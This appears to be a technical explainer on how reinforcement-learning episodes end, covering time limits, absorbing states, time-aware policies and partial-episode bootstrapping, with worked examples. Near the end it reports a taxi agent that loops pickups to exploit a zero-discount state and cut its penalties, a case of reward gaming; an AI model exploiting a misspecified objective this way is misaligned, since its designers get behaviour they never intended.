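# Episode endings, time limits and what trained policies do when run past them

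## What an episode's end leaves undecided

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which ends when the program reaches a goal, fails or runs out of steps. The environment then resets and the next episode begins, so the program experiences almost nothing of what comes after an episode's end. People sometimes leave a trained program running past its goal or past the step limit used in training, and its behaviour then depends on things that training may never have shaped.

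### The basic terms

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (second edition, 2018). The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each discrete time step, the agent receives the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and the next state. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model, the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and its input is whatever the agent observes, which may be less than the full state.

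The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Counting from step t, it is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step, nine steps after the first, counts for about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

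The value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows a particular policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An algorithm could estimate both by waiting for each episode to finish and averaging the returns. Many algorithms bootstrap instead, which means they add the reward just received to the discounted estimate of the next state's value, using that estimate in place of the rewards not yet observed.

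### Two ways to end, and one notation

An episode ends in termination when something in the task ends it, such as the agent escaping from the maze or the robot falling over. The state in which this happens is a terminal state. If a step limit runs out while the task is still going on, the ending is a time-out, which software usually calls truncation. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, reports the two with separate signals. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the library's documentation, explains that this is because an algorithm should bootstrap from the last state after a time-out but not after a termination.

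Step limits exist for practical reasons. Without one, an agent early in training might wander in circles forever, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* points out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) adds that frequent resets expose the agent to more varied states than one long run would. Once a policy is good enough, the limit can be the only thing that ends its episodes. In pole-balancing, an old exercise that Sutton and Barto use, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright, and the attempt fails when the pole tips too far or the cart runs off its track. A policy that has mastered the task never fails, so all its episodes end by time-out, at moments unrelated to the pole.

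Episodes of different lengths are awkward to write in one notation, because some returns are finite sums and others are infinite. Sutton and Barto solve this by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero on every step. If an episode gives rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and then stops, its undiscounted return is 3, and adding infinitely many zeros doesn't change that. The same holds with discounting. The value of a terminal state is always zero, because every reward after it is zero. Pardo and colleagues note that researchers commonly represent time-outs this way too.

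The convention is still in everyday use. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, calls it standard for goal-directed tasks and remarks that a simulated run past the goal continues "only for notational convenience". *Deep SPI* (2025), a paper on improving policies safely, instead uses a reset state that gives no reward and leads back to the initial state with probability one, whatever the agent does. Both notations give the same return as long as the algorithm stops adding up rewards when the episode ends. In both, the agent's action in the final state has no effect.

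### A corridor with an untrained cell

A corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, shows the consequence. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Every episode starts in cell 1. Reaching the goal, cell 4, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves give no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The agent learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of cell and action. After each move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it changes a single entry:

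Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards its new target, and "max" is the largest entry in the row for the next cell. If the move ended the episode, the target is just r.

Start with zeros everywhere and α = 0.5. During the first episode the agent blunders about, and nothing changes until it steps from cell 3 into cell 4. That step raises the entry for "right" in cell 3 from 0 to 0.5. Suppose the second episode goes straight down the corridor. The move from cell 2 now leads to a cell whose best entry is 0.5, so "right" in cell 2 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and "right" in cell 3 goes up to 0.75. On a third straight run the effect reaches cell 1, where "right" becomes about 0.1. With enough exploration the table settles at these values:

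| Cell | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 (goal) | initial value | initial value |

An agent that takes the action with the higher entry moves right in cells 1, 2 and 3, which is optimal. The last row, for cell 4, still holds the programmer's initial values. The algorithm changes an entry only after the agent takes that action in that cell, and the agent has never acted in cell 4 because each episode ended when the agent reached it.

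More training would not help. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, under conditions that include trying every action in every state infinitely often. The agent never tries any action in cell 4, however many episodes it completes. The proof is still sound, because the missing row is irrelevant to the problem as posed. *Markov decision processes* (2025), a convergence analysis of a related method that averages complete returns, makes the point in passing. It constructs two versions of the algorithm and shows that their policies agree at every state outside the absorbing set. The policies can differ inside that set because the algorithm never uses the values there.

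If the run continued, a tabular agent's action in cell 4 would depend on the table's initial values. The pseudocode in Sutton and Barto's section *Q-learning* lets the programmer choose these arbitrarily, except that terminal entries start at zero. That leaves "left" and "right" tied in cell 4. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the agent's behaviour at its goal depends on the order of that list. The zeros reflect the convention that nothing after the end counts, not an estimate of what would follow from moving left or right.

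If a neural network replaces the table, the untrained cell no longer keeps its initial values. All cells share the same weights, so each update for cells 1 to 3 also changes the outputs for cell 4. If the input is the cell's number, "right" probably has the highest value at cell 4 too, since it does at cells 1, 2 and 3 and a smooth function tends to continue the pattern. The agent would then stay at the goal in this corridor because a wall blocks it, but in a longer corridor it would move past the goal. If the input is instead a picture in which the agent's marker covers the goal's marker, the network was never trained to choose an action from such a picture, and a guess about what it would do is much harder to justify.

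Experiments give some reason for caution about such guesses. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network, on a copy of the Atari game Amidar. The player earns reward by tracing the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. They then started a trained agent from its usual position with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by an order of magnitude. The result shows that a trained policy can perform much worse in a state that looks almost identical to familiar ones to a person, although the networks are old and the experiment covers only one game.

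Witty and colleagues sort states into those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could meet under some other policy, and those no policy can reach from a starting state. The goal cell fits this scheme badly because the agent meets it in every successful episode, which makes it one of the most familiar states, but has never had to act there.

Generalisation can also help the agent. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) discusses an argument that a network can represent two states similarly even when neither can be reached from the other, so that what it learned about one carries over to the other. Training on other states might therefore help the agent in a goal state. Whether it does depends on the network and the other states it was trained on, and the reward the agent collected during its episodes contains no information about this.

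### Optimizing systems and attractors

People often describe a trained agent as heading for its goal, the way a thermostat heads for its set temperature. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) turns this sort of description into a definition. An optimizing system is one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

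Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce its error. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges to 1.414. Billiard balls rolling on a table fail Flint's test. They always come to rest, but moving one of them while they roll changes where they stop. A bottle cap fails for a different reason. It keeps the water in, but the set of configurations it preserves is no smaller than the set it starts from, and a molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

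The definition applies to the whole system, without first dividing it into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. For a trained agent, the whole system is the closed loop of policy and environment. If both are deterministic, a map f takes each state of the loop to the next, and applying f repeatedly gives the agent's future.

Flint notes that his concept is very close to that of an attractor in dynamical systems. John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define an attracting set by three conditions: the map f carries the set onto itself, trajectories that start close enough to the set stay close to it, and every trajectory from some surrounding region converges to it. The set's basin of attraction consists of all the starting points whose trajectories converge to it. An attractor, in one common sense, is an attracting set, such as a fixed point or a repeating cycle,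 whose motion can't be split into separate parts.

Repetition alone is not enough, and Flint's essay is inconsistent on this point. Flint first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a nudge moves it into a new orbit and it does not return to the old one, but later gives a satellite as an example of a stable cycle. The first claim is correct by Milnor's conditions.

Mathematicians define "attractor" in different ways. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed a looser one, which drops the requirement that nearby trajectories stay nearby. It requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up at the set, and that no smaller closed set have an equal chance. Milnor also reports, in the lecture notes, that a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the term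 because it seemed to imply a force pulling things towards an end. He replied that it only describes where typical trajectories go.

All these definitions concern what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, so they are awkward to apply to an episodic agent, whose episodes have finitely many steps. In the corridor, training fixes f(1) = 2, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 4. Under the absorbing-state convention, f(4) = 4, so the goal is a fixed point, the whole corridor is its basin, and an agent moved from cell 3 back to cell 1 will reach the goal again. Flint's definition seems to fit well. If the same task is written with a reset, so that f(4) = 1, the loop cycles through all four cells forever. The set it settles into is then the entire corridor, so there is no small target set, much as with the bottle cap. The policy and its returns are the same in both cases. Only the notation for the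 ending differs, and the agent determines neither value of f(4).

Flint suggests requiring the tendency towards the target only up to some time T, which would let the corridor agent qualify. He meant this to handle the fact that every physical machine eventually runs out of power and decays, which shouldn't stop us from saying that a thermostat regulates a room. A horizon of years handles that and still leaves plenty of time to see whether the system stays on target. If T is instead the moment the agent reaches the goal, the definition covers only the approach, so a policy that would stay in cell 4 and one that would walk straight out again both satisfy it.

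With the bookkeeping removed, f(4) is the cell that the policy's action in cell 4 leads to in the real corridor. The agent stays in cell 4 if it moves right into the wall and goes to cell 3 if it moves left. The same gap exists for larger agents wherever their episodes stopped, whether at a goal or a step limit. If such an agent keeps running, where does the closed loop go, and what evidence would show that it will stay there?

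## Deciding whether the time limit belongs to the task

When a step limit ended the training episodes, whether that limit belongs to the task depends first on what the designer meant by it. The designer may care about performance only up to the limit, or may have added the limit for convenience in training and want the agent to do well for as long as it runs. Pardo and colleagues call these time-limited and time-unlimited tasks, and show that each needs a different treatment in training.

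### What the limit is for

A simple test is whether a reward one step after the limit would matter to the person who wants the task done. In a game scored over two minutes, a point scored after time runs out doesn't count, so the limit belongs to the task. A robot that has to walk across a building should still be upright after ten seconds, so a ten-second limit on training runs isn't part of its task.

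You often can't tell from an environment's code whether the time limit belongs to the task. Pardo and colleagues use the same simulated hopping robot, with identical physics and reward, for two tasks. In one it races for 300 steps, and in the other it should hop indefinitely.

In a time-limited task the return stops at the limit T:

Gₜ:ₜ₌ᴛ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T

In a time-limited task, the sum of rewards stops at the limit, so it is finite even without discounting and γ can be 1. The agent needs to observe how much time is left, and the algorithm should count no rewards after the limit. In a time-unlimited task, the sum continues past the limit, so the agent doesn't need to observe the time left, and the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state at a time-out. The Farama Foundation counts even a time limit as a termination if it is built into the task.

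### Remaining time as part of the state

In a time-limited task, a robot in a given position with 200 steps left has a different future from one in the same position with two steps left. The full state is therefore the pair of the position s and the remaining time T − t. Pardo and colleagues picture a stack of T copies of the environment. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, and the last copy leads to a terminal state. The value function takes both arguments:

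v(s, T − t) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T | Sₜ = s]

Here E is the expected value when the agent follows its policy, and v(s, 0) = 0 because no rewards remain. After a move to s′ with reward r, the learning target is r + γv(s′, T − t − 1), or just r on the last step.

An agent without a clock has only one value for a state s, so it confuses situations that differ only in the time left, a problem called state aliasing. For the same state, the training target is sometimes r and sometimes r + γv(s′), and the agent's estimate drifts towards an average that may be wrong for every amount of remaining time. The endings also look random to the agent, with a probability that depends on its own behaviour. If it stays in its starting state for the whole episode, one in every T steps from that state ends the episode, but if it leaves for good on the first step, none do (for T above 1). The environment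 therefore appears to change as the policy changes during training.

When a task has a time limit, the optimal policy can depend on how much time is left. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, describes a stationary phase, in which the optimal policy does not depend on time, followed by a non-stationary phase near the end, when few future rewards remain. Control theorists call a related pattern the turnpike property. With an infinite horizon, there is no final phase, and the optimal policy never depends on time.

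### Three small problems

Pardo and colleagues built several toy tasks to isolate the effect. The Last Moment problem has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where staying gives no reward and jumping to B gives a reward of 1. B has no exit, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, an agent that jumps with n steps left, counting the jump itself, scores 2 − n. The best total is 1, from jumping on the last step. Jumping one step earlier gives 0.

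A time-aware policy, one that receives the remaining time as an input, can learn to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump. An agent without a clock has to treat A the same way at every step. When T is 3 or more, the best it can do is stay put, for a total of 0. Pardo and colleagues claim this for every T above 1, but at T = 2 an agent that flips a coin at each step averages 0.25, because a quarter of the time it stays once and then jumps. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes more generally that with a finite horizon, the best time-independent policy can be worth significantly less than the best time-dependent one.

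If the run continues for 100 steps past the limit, the ranking reverses. The agent that jumped at the right moment is stuck in the trap, and its total falls to −99. The agent that never jumped still has 0.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the reward is 50 for reaching the top-right corner, 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner, −1 for each move and 0 for staying in place. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained two Q-learning agents on this task with γ = 0.99. The time-aware agent, which had a separate table for each time step, learned to go to the nearest goal if it had enough time and to stay in place otherwise. The agent with a single table always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

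The arithmetic shows where the mistake comes from. A cell next to the large goal gets a value of 49, since one move is always enough. From a cell further away, the agent may have one, two or three steps left, so about two thirds of its updates include the value of the next cell:

v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ max v(s′)) + ⅓(−1)

The maximum is over the neighbouring cells. By this formula, a cell's value is about 31 at two moves from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. But an agent can't make four moves in three steps, so if the other goal is no nearer, the correct value of the cell four moves away is 0. An agent that starts there walks for three steps, fails to arrive and scores −3.

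The best behaviour in this task doesn't require a clock. An agent could go to a goal from any cell within three moves of it and stay put everywhere else, and it would always have enough time. The missing clock causes problems during training, when value spreads to cells from which the goal cannot be reached in time. Pardo and colleagues point out that methods that average complete returns avoid this, though they would still fail at the Last Moment problem. Here too, a longer run favours the agent that did worse, since it would reach the goal on its fourth step.

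In the Queue of Cars problem, the agent must decide whether to risk overtaking. Its car is behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and reaching the exit earns a reward of 1. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of causing a crash, which ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues set the time limit at 15 steps.

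Suppose the agent is one slot from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if waiting fails. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking at once. The best action in the same slot therefore depends on how many steps are left.

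Over the whole road, the best policy with a clock reaches the exit in time in about 60% of episodes, compared with about 30% for an agent that always waits and about 35% for one that always overtakes. A policy that mixes the two actions based only on position does better than either fixed rule, but it can't respond to a lucky or unlucky start. In the experiments, the time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk to the distance and time left, while agents without a clock learned various worse mixtures of the two actions, depending on the random seed.

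### Simulated robots and the final dive

Pardo and colleagues also trained policies on 19 control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a neural-network policy in small updates. One version of the policy received the remaining time as an extra input, and the other received only the usual observations. The time limit was 50 steps in one task and 1,000 in the rest.

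At γ = 0.99, standard and time-aware PPO often improved at the same rate at first, but standard PPO then levelled off, for example on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The time limit would explain this timing. Early in training the robots usually fall before reaching the limit, but better policies reach it more often and then receive inconsistent returns for states that look alike. With γ = 1, standard PPO often got drastically worse, while the time-aware version was much more stable.

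A pole-balancing task shows why the discount matters. A policy that never drops the pole earns 1 per step, so without discounting its true value falls in a straight line from 1,000 to 0 over the episode. At γ = 0.99, the value stays close to 100 until the last few hundred steps. A network given the time as an input learned both curves, but a network without that input learned only a constant, which fits the discounted curve far better than the straight line.

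The most relevant result for longer runs came from the hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. An episode ends early if its body drops below a height of 0.7 metres. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This is the better way to hop if the task is a 300-step race, because the extra distance raises the return and the fall comes too late to reduce it.

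The hopper without a clock did not learn the dive. At γ = 1 it often learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. That is a poor result for a race, and it shows that leaving out the clock is not enough to produce a good policy for indefinite hopping.

### What practice has kept

These experiments tested one algorithm on versions of the benchmarks that are now old, but later work supports the main finding. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used another simulator and several algorithms. It added the remaining time to the observations in every experiment with a time limit, and reports that this had a "great impact on performance".

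The problem is often milder than in the toy tasks. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without a clock often do fairly well. They suggest that the limit may be so long that the agent seldom reaches it, a low discount factor may hide the conflict, or something else in the observation, such as the distance travelled, may reveal the time. An agent with memory can also track time on its own. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce time intervals and found that networks with and without internal memory both succeeded, by different mechanisms. So a policy's behaviour may still depend on time after the clock is removed from its input.

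Current libraries let the designer decide. Gymnasium has a wrapper that adds the step count to the observation, and the Farama Foundation calls information about the remaining time essential when the limit is part of the task. In robot simulation, Isaac Lab makes the choice a setting called "is_finite_horizon" (*Source code for omni.isaac.lab.envs.direct_rl_env_cfg*). By default it is off, and the learning algorithm receives a time-out signal and bootstraps. Switching it on only suppresses that signal, so the designer still has to add the time to the policy's observation.

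Some recent work uses the clock to control how a policy behaves. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm's policy with two extra inputs, the remaining time and a ratio that sets how fast the internal clock runs. Training also penalised finishing early or late and limited how violently objects could move. On the tightest schedule, the arm completed three real tasks 18–48% faster than a policy without these inputs, partly by sliding and throwing a cube that the other policy carefully lifted and placed. With more time, it handled objects gently. The same network therefore behaves differently depending on its clock, even when the objects are in the same place. Anyone who runs it for longer has to decide what the clock should read.

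### When the clock reaches zero

A time-aware policy has no defined behaviour once its clock reaches zero. In the gridworld, the agent has one table for each of its three steps and none for a fourth. A neural network will still output an action, but it was never trained to respond to a clock that has run out.

Ordinary software can produce such readings. SB3-Contrib is an add-on to a popular library of training algorithms. The wrapper in its *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* sets the clock to 1 minus the fraction of the episode already used. It declares a range of 0 to 1 but does not stop the clock at 0, so if the limit were 1,000 steps, the policy would receive −0.5 at step 1,500. The wrapper in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* counts up instead. Its declared range for pole-balancing is 0 to 500, so step 501 would fall outside it.

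A network given a negative remaining time has to generalise, and continuing the trend it learned may be wrong. In the Queue of Cars, the agent should take more risks as time runs out. If the network extends this pattern below zero, the car will keep overtaking, although without a time limit it would be certain to reach the exit by waiting.

One possible repair is to freeze the clock. The SB3-Contrib wrapper has a test mode that does this, intended to check whether the agent has only memorised a sequence of actions. Its documentation says that the frozen value is zero, but the code sets it to 1. The difference could be large for a hopper, since zero marks the moment of the dive and 1 means that the whole episode remains. Even 1 is not safe, because the clock reads 1 in training only at the start of an episode, so the policy was not trained on that reading with the robot at full speed. A value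 from the middle of the episode would be closer to what occurred in training, and it should also give sensible behaviour for longer if the optimal policy has a long stationary phase.

A frozen clock can also fail if the policy has learned to use time in place of location, because the two no longer match. Pardo and colleagues note that if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, an optimal policy can depend on time alone. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the general mechanism policy confounding. Once an agent follows the same path in every episode, one observation can substitute for another, and the network may stop using the one it would need elsewhere. In one of their mazes, PPO agents learned to infer the correct goal from their location instead of remembering a signal shown at the start. When a patch of ice pushed them onto another path, they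 could no longer choose correctly.

The clock also affects whether the closed loop can have an attractor. While the clock is running, the full state of the loop never repeats, because the remaining time falls at every step. A hopper's leg movements may look like a steady cycle, but its next action depends partly on the clock, and near the end it breaks from the cycle and dives. Where the loop settles is undefined until someone specifies what the clock does after zero. Restarting the clock when it reaches zero would be too late for the hopper, which is already falling.

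The early experiments do not settle whether the time limit belongs to the task when the agent should hold a position. Pardo and colleagues trained time-aware policies to bring a simulated arm to a target and to balance a pole, but they did not extend either task to an unlimited run. They saw no particular value in having the arm stay at its target long after reaching it.

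## Training across a time-out without distorting values

If the designer wants a task to continue past the step limit, the limit should not affect the values the agent learns. Pardo and colleagues address this with a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping, in which the environment still resets at the limit but the algorithm bootstraps from the last state.

### The two targets

After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the target for the value of s is

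- r, if the move ended in a termination
- r + γv(s′), in all other cases, including a time-out

Here v is the current estimate of the value function. A time-out therefore gets the same target as an ordinary step. The only extra work is to store s′, the state when the time limit was reached, and evaluate it before starting the new episode.

Some algorithms add up rewards over many steps before they bootstrap. For them the value splits into an observed part and an estimated part:

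v(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T + γᵀ⁻ᵗv(S_T) | Sₜ = s]

The last term represents everything after the time limit T. An algorithm that drops this term is solving the time-limited task without letting the agent observe the time.

The rule applies to any cutoff that the task did not cause, which in principle includes a language model's response hitting a length limit. Pardo and colleagues also suggest cutting episodes short on purpose. In training schemes that start the agent near its goal and gradually move the start further away, an episode could stop as soon as the agent enters a state whose value is already well estimated. That value would then replace the rewards the agent would have collected afterwards.

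### A value of 100 that comes out as 69 or 75

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 on every step forever, and every moment looks the same to it, so there is only one state. At γ = 0.99, the value of that state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose every training run stops after 300 steps and the time-out counts as a termination.

Take first an algorithm that averages observed returns. With n steps left, the return is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). That is about 95 at the start of the episode and 1 on its last step. The average over all 300 steps is

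100 × [1 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁰⁰)/300] = 100 × (1 − 94.15/300) ≈ 69

An algorithm that makes one-step updates gets a different wrong answer. In 299 updates out of 300 the target is 1 + 0.99v, and in the remaining one it is just 1. The estimate settles, on average, where

v = 1 + (299/300) × 0.99v, so v = 1/(1 − 0.9867) ≈ 75

The second figure is higher because one-step updates don't account for when the time-out comes. They make it a 1-in-300 chance on every step, which leaves an average of 300 steps to go at any moment, compared with about 150 in the real episodes.

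Bootstrapping at the time-out removes both errors. The one-step equation becomes v = 1 + 0.99v, so v = 100. The longer sums also give 100, because 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.99ⁿ × 100 = 100 for every n.

A longer limit reduces the error by an amount that depends on the discount factor. Raising the limit to 1,000 steps raises the one-step estimate from 75 to about 91. If γ is 0.999, though, the true value is 1,000 and the same limit gives an estimate of only about 500.

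The agent chooses by comparing options, so this error does harm because it affects some options more than others. A fall ends the rewards, so its value is zero with or without the error. An agent that values staying upright at 75 instead of 100 therefore underestimates the loss from a fall by a quarter. The error is also larger for states that the agent mostly reaches late in an episode than for states it passes through early.

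### The same rule in generalised advantage estimation

PPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, trains its policy on advantages. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which it beats the policy's average behaviour in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built an estimate of it from one-step errors:

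δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, so the estimate has little noise but is biased whenever V is wrong. At λ = 1 the sum simplifies to the discounted return minus V(Sₜ), which is noisy but isn't biased by mistakes in V. Values in between trade bias against noise.

Programs compute the sum backwards through the stored data, using Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁. At the end of an episode, they must determine which next value goes into δₜ and whether Âₜ₊₁ carries over. It must not carry over at any kind of ending, because the next entry in memory belongs to another episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast GPU routines for these calculations, distinguishes both kinds of ending from a third boundary, where the batch of collected data stops while the episode is still running.

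| Boundary | Next value used in δₜ | Carry-over from later steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination | 0 | 0 |
| Time-out | V of the state at the limit | 0 |
| Batch ends, episode continues | V of the next state | none collected yet |

In the single-state example, if V is correctly 100, the error on an ordinary step is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. Treating the time-out as a termination makes the error on the last step 1 − 100 = −99. With λ = 0.95, the estimated advantage ten steps earlier is −99 × 0.9405¹⁰, or about −54. PPO would make those last actions less likely, although they were as good as all the others.

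If V then drops to 75, the one-step errors average roughly zero, with about +0.25 on each of the first 299 steps and −74 on the last. The agent still receives a large negative error at the end of each episode for a time-out it did not cause and cannot predict.

### Pardo and colleagues' experiments

Pardo and colleagues first returned to their gridworld with two goals and three-step episodes. With bootstrapping at time-outs, the agent now learned to go for the goal with the larger reward from everywhere, rather than the nearest goal. This is optimal when time is unlimited.

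A three-step episode is too short to cover the whole route from a distant cell. But each episode starts in a random cell, so the agent builds up the values along the route across episodes. The cells two, three and four moves from the large goal are now worth 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6, up from about 31, 20 and 12.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* compares PPO with and without partial-episode bootstrapping on the simulated hopper and a two-legged walker, using γ = 0.99 and ten random seeds. Training episodes stopped at 300 steps, while evaluation episodes could last a million. Standard PPO was also trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO on both robots, and the paper concludes that short training episodes are enough. Its introduction reports that a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million, about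 two hours of simulated time.

For anyone who wants to leave a policy running, the two-hour run is more informative than the learning curves. The curves plot the discounted sum of rewards, and at γ = 0.99 the first 459 steps of a steady reward make up 99% of that sum. A hopper that fell at step 1,000 would score almost the same as one that never fell. The curves therefore show better hopping over the first few hundred steps, and the evidence of endurance comes from the two-hour run, in which the robot was reportedly still hopping after a million steps.

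Their third test, the Infinite Cube Pusher, has no terminal state. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube around a walled area. When the cube touches a target, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random position. The walls stop the cube slightly before they stop the ball, so the ball can always get behind a cube in a corner.

Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and evaluation lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO. Because the episode continues after a success, this agent practices acting after it reaches a target, unlike the corridor agent in cell 4. Bootstrapping lets it count the value of being well placed for the next target, even when time runs out before it gets there.

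The last experiment concerns experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past moves in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. Zhang and Sutton showed in 2017 that a large buffer can badly hurt learning. One of their tests was a gridworld with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect with tabular Q-learning over 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at time-outs, learning became much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

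Their explanation is that time-outs happen in different places as the agent improves, so the endings stored in the buffer go out of date. The penalty probably makes this worse. Without discounting, a cell 40 moves from the goal has a true value of −40. If the agent once ran out of time on a move from that cell, the stored target is −1, as if the goal were next door. A large buffer keeps such false exits for a long time and goes on teaching them. (The paper's text says that this test used no discount, while the figure's caption gives γ = 0.99. The false exits are attractive in both cases.)

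### Later tests on walking robots

Reda, Tao and van de Panne tested the same change in *Learning to Locomote* (2020), calling it "infinite bootstrap". They used a different simulator, PyBullet, and algorithm, TD3, which learns from a replay buffer. Over ten seeds, the gains were clearest for the four-legged "ant" and the two-legged "half-cheetah", the robots that reach the 1,000-step limit most readily. The half-cheetah's episodes all end by time-out because no rule ends them when it falls. Robots that fall early seldom reach the limit, so the change can't help them much.

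Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the problem while training thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. Their value network could learn to predict falls but not time-outs, because its inputs did not include the time. They added the estimated future value to the reward on the time-out step, which gives the same target. This reduced the value network's error and raised the total reward by roughly 10–20%.

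They also looked into why so many programs had worked without the distinction. Many implementations assumed that episodes never timed out, or timed out only on the last step of a batch, where the program bootstraps anyway. With thousands of robots, each contributes only a short part of an episode to each batch. At 25 steps per batch, one of their 20-second episodes spans 40 batches, and its time-out can fall on any step of the last batch.

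### Putting the ending in the discount factor

A discount of zero can also mark the end of an episode, without an absorbing state or a special case in the target. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount factor depend on the transition, as γ(s, a, s′). The return multiplies each reward by all the discounts before it, so a single discount of zero removes all later rewards.

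White's example is a chain of three states with a reward of −1 per step. Moving right from the third state ends the episode and puts the agent back in the first. Setting γ(s₃, right, s₁) = 0 makes this reset an ordinary transition but excludes later rewards from the return, so the returns are the same as with an absorbing state.

The discount has to be attached to the transition, because attaching it to a state gives some moves the wrong value. If every arrival in s₁ has a discount of zero, the move right from s₃ correctly gets a value of −1. But the move left from s₂ also arrives in s₁, so it gets a value of −1 too, as if it ended the task.

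White gives an example of such a mistake in a taxi task, where the taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them, and each step carries a penalty of at least 1. When the discount was zero in any state with the taxi at the pickup point and the passenger aboard, the agent collected the passenger, drove one cell away, came back, and repeated this indefinitely. Each time it came back, the zero discount removed all later penalties from the total, so the agent was penalized less for looping than for driving to the destination.

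The most successful version used a discount of 0.1 on the pickup action. Rewards after the pickup then still had some influence, so the taxi approached the passenger facing a convenient way. Its total reward was −7.7, compared with −8 when the pickup discount was zero.

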